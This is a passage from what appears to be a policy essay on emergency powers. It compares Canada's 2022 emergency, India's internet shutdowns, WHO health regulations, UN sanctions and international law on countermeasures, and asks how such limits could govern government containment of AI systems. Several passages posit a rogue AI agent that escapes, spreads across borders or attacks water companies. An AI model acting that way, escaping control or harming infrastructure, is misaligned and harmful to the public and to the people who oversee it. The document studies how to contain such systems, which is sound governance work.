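Without official records, the best-known figures come from Access Now, which relies heavily on news reports and local groups:

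| Year | Shutdowns counted in India | Change in the law |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 134 | |
| 2019 | 121 | |
| 2020 | 109 | *Bhasin* ruling in January; 15-day limit in November |
| 2021 | 106 | |
| 2022 | 84 | |
| 2023 | 116 | |
| 2024 | 84 | New rules in November |

The number of shutdowns fell after 2020, but it had been falling already, and it rose again in 2023. The count also treats a shutdown of a few hours in one district the same as one lasting months across a state. These figures are therefore weak evidence that the 2020 changes reduced the use of the power, though they don't rule out a small effect. The 2024 rules came too late in the year to affect that year's total much.

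### Which limits worked

| Limit | Canada, 2022 | India |
|---|---|---|
| Expiry | Never reached; government revoked the declaration on day nine | Orders expired, but officials issued new ones |
| Vote | Commons approved; Senate did not vote in time | None required |
| Publication | Immediate | Required by the court from 2020, but many states did not comply |
| Committee review | Members of both houses; years late | Civil servants from the government that gave the order |
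| Outside inquiry | Finished on time | None required |
| Courts | Unlawful, after 23 months | Set strict principles after five months but left Kashmir's shutdown in place |
| Compensation | Available, but apparently little used | None |

Canada's limits did more to open the government's decision to scrutiny than to shorten the emergency. The declaration forced a debate, the inquiry obtained the cabinet's evidence, and the courts used that evidence to reject the government's case. India's court issued a ruling at least as protective as Canada's, and much sooner, but nobody outside the government was responsible for checking whether officials followed it.

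Public visibility explains only part of the difference. Everyone in Kashmir knew that the internet was off, and the blackout made news around the world, but they didn't have the order or the reasons for it. Canada's government had to publish its declaration and explain its decision to Parliament within days, which gave its opponents reasons they could challenge. If a large AI model were shut down, its users would notice as readily as people in Kashmir did, and they might know just as little about why.

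Both countries had independent courts, so the difference must lie partly in what the judges ordered. In December 2019, a month before *Bhasin*, the high court in the north-eastern state of Assam ordered officials to restore mobile internet after about eight days. In March 2022 the high court in Calcutta suspended an order that cut off internet access during school exams. These judges gave people a remedy while it still mattered. The Canadian courts could only declare the emergency unlawful years later, which may deter the next government but did not help families whose accounts had been frozen.

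Changing the government does little to restrain a power that rival parties all find convenient. Several Indian states with fiercely contested elections used shutdowns often. Rajasthan was among the most frequent users while it was governed by the Congress party, which was in opposition nationally. Political competition may still have mattered in Canada, where the government needed another party's votes and the Conservatives opposed the declaration throughout, whereas Jammu and Kashmir had no elected legislature from 2018 to 2024.

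How often a government uses a power may matter most. Canada made one declaration in 34 years and could devote a 2,000-page report to it. A country with about a hundred shutdowns a year could not investigate each one as thoroughly, and its newspapers and judges would lose interest in most of them. But strict limits may make declarations rare, because a minister who faces a vote and a public inquiry has good reason to try something else first. Some of Canada's apparent restraint could also come from the use of provincial emergency laws, which have weaker safeguards. Ontario declared an emergency three days before the federal government did.

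Two countries are too few to separate these explanations, especially as they differ in size, wealth and the amount of violence they face. Canada's limits came as a package, so we cannot tell from its experience what any single limit would achieve alone. Its emergency lasted only nine days, so we also cannot tell whether Parliament would have refused a fifth renewal. Both governments were trying to control people, who can go home or go to court, and officials might behave differently if the threat were software that might still be running.

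How often a government is likely to use emergency powers over AI depends on the measure. It might isolate a cloud region once in a decade, and could hold a vote and a full inquiry each time. It might order companies to slow down or suspend misbehaving agents every week, and those orders would be vulnerable to the failures seen in India. They need limits that work without special effort. An order could have no legal force until it appears in a central register, with sensitive details sealed for a judge. The register could also send a case to court automatically once consecutive orders passed a set number of days. Outside reviewers could then examine a random sample in depth, including some orders that nobody had complained about.

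## Can these limits work across borders?

The limits in Canada and India depended on national parliaments and courts, and no parliament or court has general authority over every country. When the US government made Anthropic withdraw two models in June 2026, people in other countries also lost access to them, although their governments had no say. An agreement between states could give those governments a say, but it would need substitutes for the legislature that renews a domestic power and the court that reviews it.

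The International Court of Justice, the UN's main court, can decide a dispute only if the states involved accept its authority. Of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council, only Britain accepts that authority in advance for most kinds of dispute. Gruetzemacher writes that dealing with an AI system entrenched around the world will require governments either to coordinate or to breach one another's sovereignty, but he leaves the geopolitics aside. With the global options that RAND examined, one government could damage networks that everyone uses.

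### Three months at a time

The nearest working model is the *International Health Regulations (IHR 2005)* (2005) of the World Health Organization (WHO), the UN's health agency. The regulations bind almost every country and let WHO's director-general declare an international health emergency after consulting an expert committee. The committee also advises on ending the emergency and on what countries should do in the meantime, according to WHO (2023). The director-general doesn't have to follow its advice. In July 2022 he declared an emergency over mpox although nine committee members opposed it and six supported it.

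During an emergency, WHO issues temporary recommendations, such as to screen travellers. These expire after three months unless WHO renews them (ASIL Insights, 2024). They must also be no more intrusive, and no more restrictive of travel and trade, than reasonable alternatives that would protect people equally well. This requirement is close to the necessity question in a British proportionality test.

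The recommendations are only advice. A country may go further if it has scientific grounds, but if its measure significantly interferes with international traffic, such as by refusing entry to travellers, it must tell WHO within 48 hours, give its reasons and review the measure within three months. WHO can ask it to reconsider, and any affected country can ask for talks. On paper, a government that closes its border must explain itself sooner than an American official would under the AI Kill Switch Act, which sets no deadline for the report to Congress.

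The three-month limit has not stopped long emergencies. WHO declared polio an international emergency in May 2014 and was still renewing its recommendations in 2025. The regulations also set a stricter limit, that temporary recommendations may not continue past the second annual World Health Assembly after the declaration, but those on polio and Covid-19 both did. WHO had a reason to continue on polio, which was still spreading, but no outside body could make it follow its own rule.

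For long-term risks, WHO can issue standing recommendations instead. The regulations set no time limit on these, but ASIL Insights notes that the director-general set end dates for those on Covid-19 and mpox. An AI agreement could use the same two stages, with short emergency measures first and milder ones afterwards, though it should set a maximum length for both.

### What countries did during Covid-19

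WHO declared the Covid-19 emergency on 30 January 2020 and advised against restricting travel or trade. By 27 February, 38 countries had reported measures to it that significantly interfered with international traffic. Also in February, health-law scholars led by Roojin Habibi wrote that at least two-thirds of the countries with such measures had not reported them. By late April, every destination that the UN's tourism agency tracked had restricted travel.

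Failing to report was plainly a breach. It is less clear whether the restrictions themselves broke the rules, because countries may exceed WHO's advice if they have evidence, and the evidence was poor in early 2020. Some countries may have been right to ignore the advice. New Zealand, for example, closed its border in March and had very few deaths in the first two years. If an AI system were spreading, a government might have good reason to disconnect more than an international coordinator recommended, so a rule that forbade this would probably fail in the first serious emergency. A duty to give reasons is more realistic, although most governments neglected that duty in the pandemic.

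South Africa's experience during the COVID-19 pandemic is a worse sign for AI. In November 2021 its scientists reported the Omicron variant, and within about a day Britain and other countries began suspending flights. South Africa's government complained that this amounted to punishing it for detecting the variant quickly. WHO's committee advised countries in January 2022 to lift or ease such bans. By then South Africa had lost much of its summer tourist season, and the International Health Regulations gave it no right to compensation. A country that discovered a rogue AI system in one of its data centres would risk being disconnected just as quickly, so it would have a reason not to report the system.

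### What the 2025 amendments changed

Countries agreed on amendments to the International Health Regulations in June 2024, and these took effect on 19 September 2025, according to WHO (2025). The German Federal Ministry of Health's *Amendments to the International Health Regulations (IHR)* describes a new alert level, the "pandemic emergency", and a mechanism to coordinate funding for countries' preparations. Each country must also name a national authority to carry out the regulations, according to the University of Ottawa's *Global health law evolves*. AI planners would want an equivalent authority in each country so that foreign governments know whom to call.

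The new level doesn't make WHO's recommendations binding. Munoz Tellez (2025), in *New Amendments to the International Health Regulations*, writes that the amendments give WHO no new powers. The amendments also created a committee of member states to help with compliance, but it cannot punish anyone. The rules for countries that exceed WHO's advice appear largely unchanged. Centre for International Law (2024) concludes from the negotiations that states can agree on matters that are not too contentious, provided they don't have to accept strict accountability or enforcement.

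The United States rejected even these amendments in July 2025 and left WHO in January 2026. The same decision would weaken an AI agreement more. A virus can start anywhere, but many of the most capable AI systems run on American companies' machines, and other governments have little power over those machines without American help.

### The reverse veto

Under the UN Charter, the Security Council can order every member state to interrupt "postal, telegraphic, radio, and other means of communication" in response to a threat to peace. That wording seems broad enough to cover cutting off a data centre. An order needs nine of the Council's fifteen votes, and any of the five permanent members can veto it.

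Ending an order takes another resolution, which any permanent member can also veto. If the first resolution had no end date, one permanent member can keep the measure in force against the wishes of the other fourteen Council members. The lawyer David Caron called this the "reverse veto" in 1993. The standard example is Iraq, which the Council put under a near-total trade embargo in August 1990 after it invaded Kuwait. France, Russia and China came to favour easing the embargo, but the United States and Britain would not agree to lift it while they doubted that Iraq had disarmed. The Council lifted most of the embargo only in May 2003, after those two countries had invaded Iraq.

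France and others pressed for end dates, and from 2000 the Council began to include them in many new sanctions.

| Sanctions | First time limit | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Iraq, trade (1990) | None | Mostly ended in 2003, after the invasion |
| Ethiopia and Eritrea, arms (2000) | 12 months | Lapsed on time, after a peace agreement |
| Sierra Leone, rough diamonds (2000) | 18 months | Renewed twice; lapsed in 2003 |
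| Liberia, arms, diamonds and travel (2001) | 12 to 14 months | Renewed or replaced for years; the last measures ended in 2016 |
| North Korea, arms and trade (from 2006) | None | Still in force |
| Mali, travel and assets (2017) | 12 months | Ended in 2023, when Russia vetoed renewal |

End dates helped the UN Security Council drop sanctions once a conflict was over. But it kept renewing its sanctions on Liberia, much like the American national emergencies, although it dropped some of the measures along the way. The move to end dates was also incomplete. In December 2000 the Council set a 12-month limit on sanctions against the Taliban, but it removed the limit in January 2002, four months after the attacks on New York and Washington.

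Where countries hold a veto, an expiry date lets one of them end a measure by blocking its renewal, whereas without an expiry date one of them can keep the measure in force by blocking its repeal. In August 2023, 13 members of the UN Security Council voted to renew the sanctions on Mali, but Russia vetoed the renewal and the sanctions expired. In March 2024, Russia also vetoed the renewal of the expert panel that monitored sanctions on North Korea. The panel closed, but the sanctions stayed in force because they had no end date.

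If the UN Security Council ordered AI containment without an end date, a permanent member could veto lifting the order and keep a rival country's data centres offline long after the threat had passed. If the order had an end date, a permanent member that was benefiting from the rogue system, or that wanted its own industry back online, could end containment alone by vetoing renewal. A better agreement would let a large majority renew a measure without any veto, but the permanent members would be reluctant to give up their vetoes.

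The UN Security Council has twice found ways around the problem. In 2008 the European Union's highest court struck down the EU's freeze on the assets of Yassin Kadi, a Saudi businessman on the Council's terrorism list, because nobody had told him the evidence against him. The Council then appointed an ombudsperson to review such cases. Since 2011, when the ombudsperson recommends removing a name, it comes off the list after 60 days unless all fifteen members agree to keep it or one of them refers the case to the full Council. A single member can no longer keep a name on the list just by objecting in the committee. An AI agreement could give a similar role to an engineer with access to the contained machines.

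The other example is the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran. The UN Security Council lifted its sanctions, but any of the main parties to the deal could bring them back after 30 days unless the Council voted to keep them lifted. Britain, France and Germany started this process in August 2025, and the sanctions returned a month later, although Russia and China disputed whether the move was valid. States might agree to end containment earlier if they could restore it this easily. Thirty days would be far too slow for AI, and a right to restore containment at once would need a short time limit to prevent abuse.

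### Disconnecting a data centre in another country

A government might also act alone. Suppose an AI agent running in a data centre in Country B is attacking water companies in Country A. A's mildest option is to cut its own connections to the data centre. The constitution of the International Telecommunication Union, the UN agency for telecommunications, lets a country suspend international services if it notifies the other members immediately. It sets no time limit or proportionality test, and it states that members accept no responsibility towards users for damages.

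Indonesia and Malaysia did something similar in January 2026, when they blocked Grok, the chatbot made by xAI, because it was producing sexualised images of people without their consent. Both restored access within weeks. Just Security's *Grok Showed the World What Ungoverned AI Looks Like* (2026) treats the episode as a failure of coordination, because each government acted alone. The national blocks limited the harm a public chatbot could do to people in those countries. Such a block would do much less against an agent that could attack A through machines in a third country.

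If A asks B to shut down the data centre and B agrees, most of the legal problems disappear. The case is harder if B refuses or does not answer, and A's engineers break into the data centre's systems and disable them. Governments disagree about when such an intrusion is unlawful. Britain has said that no separate rule of sovereignty forbids it, while France and many others think one does. On either view, disabling a data centre would be hard to defend without some justification.

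The usual source for these justifications is the articles on state responsibility that the International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, finished in 2001. Courts treat much of what the articles say as binding custom, although they are not a treaty. Two of the justifications could apply here.

The first is a countermeasure, meaning an otherwise unlawful act that one state uses to make another stop breaking the law. It comes with most of the limits that a domestic statute would need:

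- A must first call on B to meet its obligations and offer to negotiate, although it can take urgent steps to protect its rights.
- The response must be in proportion to the injury A has suffered.
- A must choose a reversible measure as far as possible, so it should switch the servers off and avoid wiping them.
- A must stop once B complies.

Country A can take a countermeasure against Country B only if B has done something wrong, and a rogue agent's attack is not an act of B's government. B would be at fault mainly if it knew about the attack, or perhaps should have known, and failed to take reasonable steps against it. In the first hours, B may not know about the attack. A countermeasure against B also does not excuse harm A causes to Country C, whose hospitals might keep their records in the same building.

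The alternative is a plea of necessity, which doesn't require B to be at fault. A would have to show that disabling the data centre was the only way to protect an essential interest from a grave and imminent danger. A also must not seriously damage an essential interest of B or of the other countries to which A owes the duty it is breaking. If B's own hospitals depended on the data centre, the plea might fail even if the danger to A was real.

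The International Court of Justice applied the rules on necessity and countermeasures to a dispute over dams on the Danube in 1997. Hungary had abandoned its part of a joint project with Czechoslovakia in 1989, pleading necessity because it feared damage to the environment and drinking water. The court found that the dangers were too uncertain and that Hungary had other ways to deal with them. Czechoslovakia had responded in 1992 by diverting 80 to 90 per cent of the river's water on that stretch into its own canal. The court held that this response was too severe to be a lawful countermeasure, even though Hungary had broken the treaty first.

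Both findings would worry a government planning to contain an AI system abroad. The danger from such a system is usually uncertain when action would be most useful, and a provoked government can still go too far, for instance by taking a whole cloud region offline when it could have blocked one customer's traffic. But the judges were considering a slow environmental threat with eight years of hindsight. They might be more forgiving of a decision that officials had to make in an hour.

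### Who pays when states harm one another

The 2001 articles expressly leave open whether A must pay for the damage if its plea of necessity succeeds. Hungary accepted in the Danube case that it would have had to compensate its partner even if its plea had succeeded.

Arbitrators have disagreed about whether a state must compensate foreign investors for losses caused by its emergency measures. During its economic crisis of 2001 and 2002, Argentina froze gas tariffs, and American investors in its gas companies claimed compensation under an investment treaty. In 2005 the tribunal for one investor, CMS, rejected Argentina's plea of necessity and awarded $133 million. It added that a valid plea would not have removed the duty to compensate. The next year another tribunal, hearing a nearly identical claim from LG&E, accepted the plea for about 17 months of the crisis and held that the investors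 must bear their own losses for that period. It relied partly on an emergency clause in the treaty. An AI agreement could avoid this uncertainty by stating whether a state that lawfully contains a system must still pay compensation.

Space law has a clearer rule. Under a 1972 convention, a country that launches a satellite is liable for damage the satellite does on the ground, even if no one was careless. In January 1978 a Soviet satellite with a nuclear reactor broke up over northern Canada and scattered radioactive debris. Canada spent about C$14 million on the search and clean-up and claimed about C$6 million. In 1981 it accepted C$3 million from the Soviet Union, which admitted no liability.

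A similar rule for AI would make a developer's home country pay when the developer's system escapes and other countries have to contain it. This would give countries a reason to regulate their developers well. The liability would fall mainly on the United States and China, so they have the most to lose by agreeing to the rule. The satellite case took three years of negotiation and recovered only part of the cost, which suggests that even a clear rule may not bring quick or full compensation.

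### What the international AI proposals contain

Writers on AI emergencies have concentrated on how governments would start a joint response. In *The World Is Not Prepared for an AI Emergency*, published in TIME, Truby proposes that the UN coordinate it. Under this proposal, an AI emergency would be an extraordinary event that risks severe cross-border harm and that no country could handle alone. Governments could act while AI was only one suspected cause, because the first signs might look like an ordinary outage. They would agree in advance on triggers, a severity scale, a global coordinator and a list of measures such as slowing high-risk AI services.

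Acting on suspicion makes sense when proof could take weeks, but it also makes mistakes more likely, so this plan needs limits more than most. Truby says that the powers must be "lawful, proportionate, and reviewable", but does not say who would review them or how long they would last. The Centre for International Law's *We Need a Plan for When Superintelligent AI Breaks Loose* summarises a second TIME article by Truby, which adds shutdown measures and a single authorised channel for communication and containment. A single channel would help to prevent contradictory orders, but it would also give a great deal of power to whoever controlled it.

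*Serious AI Incident Prevention & Preparedness* (2026), published by the AI governance nonprofit The Future Society, covers reporting in more detail. It collects ideas from a closed meeting of 36 experts from 12 countries, who did not all agree with them. It recommends compulsory reports of severe incidents, voluntary reports of near misses, and reviews in which companies look for the causes of their own failures. It also recommends that governments have emergency powers with explicit activation thresholds, so that responses are "timely, proportional, and accountable", but it leaves governments to set those thresholds. It suggests strict liability for some serious AI incidents, so that victims need not prove fault, but this applies to harm from the AI system and not from a shutdown.

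The Berkman Klein Center's *The Case for Cross-Border AI Incident Infrastructure* (2026) introduces a later report from The Future Society, which proposes six pillars for handling cross-border incidents. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) applied eight criteria to ten incidents to test when an incident should trigger an international response. Some events, such as the theft of a model's weights or a developer losing control, lead to escalation whether or not anyone has been hurt, much as a single case of smallpox does under the International Health Regulations.

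Under the test, five of the ten incidents warranted international coordination, two warranted an alert and three warranted neither. One of those three involved military targeting, which the test excluded in line with existing legal exemptions. This exclusion leaves a large gap, since governments would probably be most secretive about a military system that escaped. The criteria also cover only the decision to escalate, so they don't limit what governments do next.

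In *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, a paper for the British institute Chatham House, Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026) want countries to draft agreements now and keep them ready for a crisis. Their precedent is a plan to cut the use of certain greenhouse gases, which the United States drafted years before countries adopted it in 2016. For domestic powers, they recommend automatic activation under set conditions, "temporary operational restrictions", judicial boundaries and strict transparency.

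The table records how far each proposal goes.

| Proposal | Expiry | Proportionality | Reporting | Review | Compensation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truby | None | Named; severity scale left to governments | Countries and companies share incident reports within minutes | Named; no reviewer | None |
| The Future Society | None | Named; thresholds left to governments | Duties on companies that rise with severity | Companies review their own incidents | For harm from AI only |
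| Chatham House | "Temporary", with no period | Triggers left to governments | Transparency named; no deadlines | Courts named; an expert network or UN panel could audit crisis prevention | None |

As in the national bills, reporting is the most developed limit, and most of the detail concerns what companies must report. None of the three proposals sets a deadline for a government to explain a containment measure to the countries it harms, although the health regulations have had one since 2007.

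Countries may find it easier to agree on what should trigger emergency powers than on how to limit them. Zhang and colleagues find that Chinese guidance and the European code for AI developers both treat loss of human control as a serious risk. Limits, however, affect sovereignty and money. Chatham House suggests that countries could put off difficult questions about enforcement, burden-sharing and sovereignty until a draft is ready for approval. This would speed up drafting, but governments might then have to argue about who may disconnect whom, and who pays, while an AI system is spreading.

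A smaller group of states could settle more of this in advance. NUS's *We Can't Wait for an AI Crisis Before Taking Action* proposes that committed states start an international AI agency without waiting for a universal treaty. Members could agree to isolate a data centre on their own territory for 24 hours if another member requests it and provides evidence. The requesting country would pay for losses if its evidence proved careless or false, and any extension would need a vote that excluded both countries. Without the United States or China, the group would cover only part of the world's computing power, but its members would still be able to test the rules among themselves.
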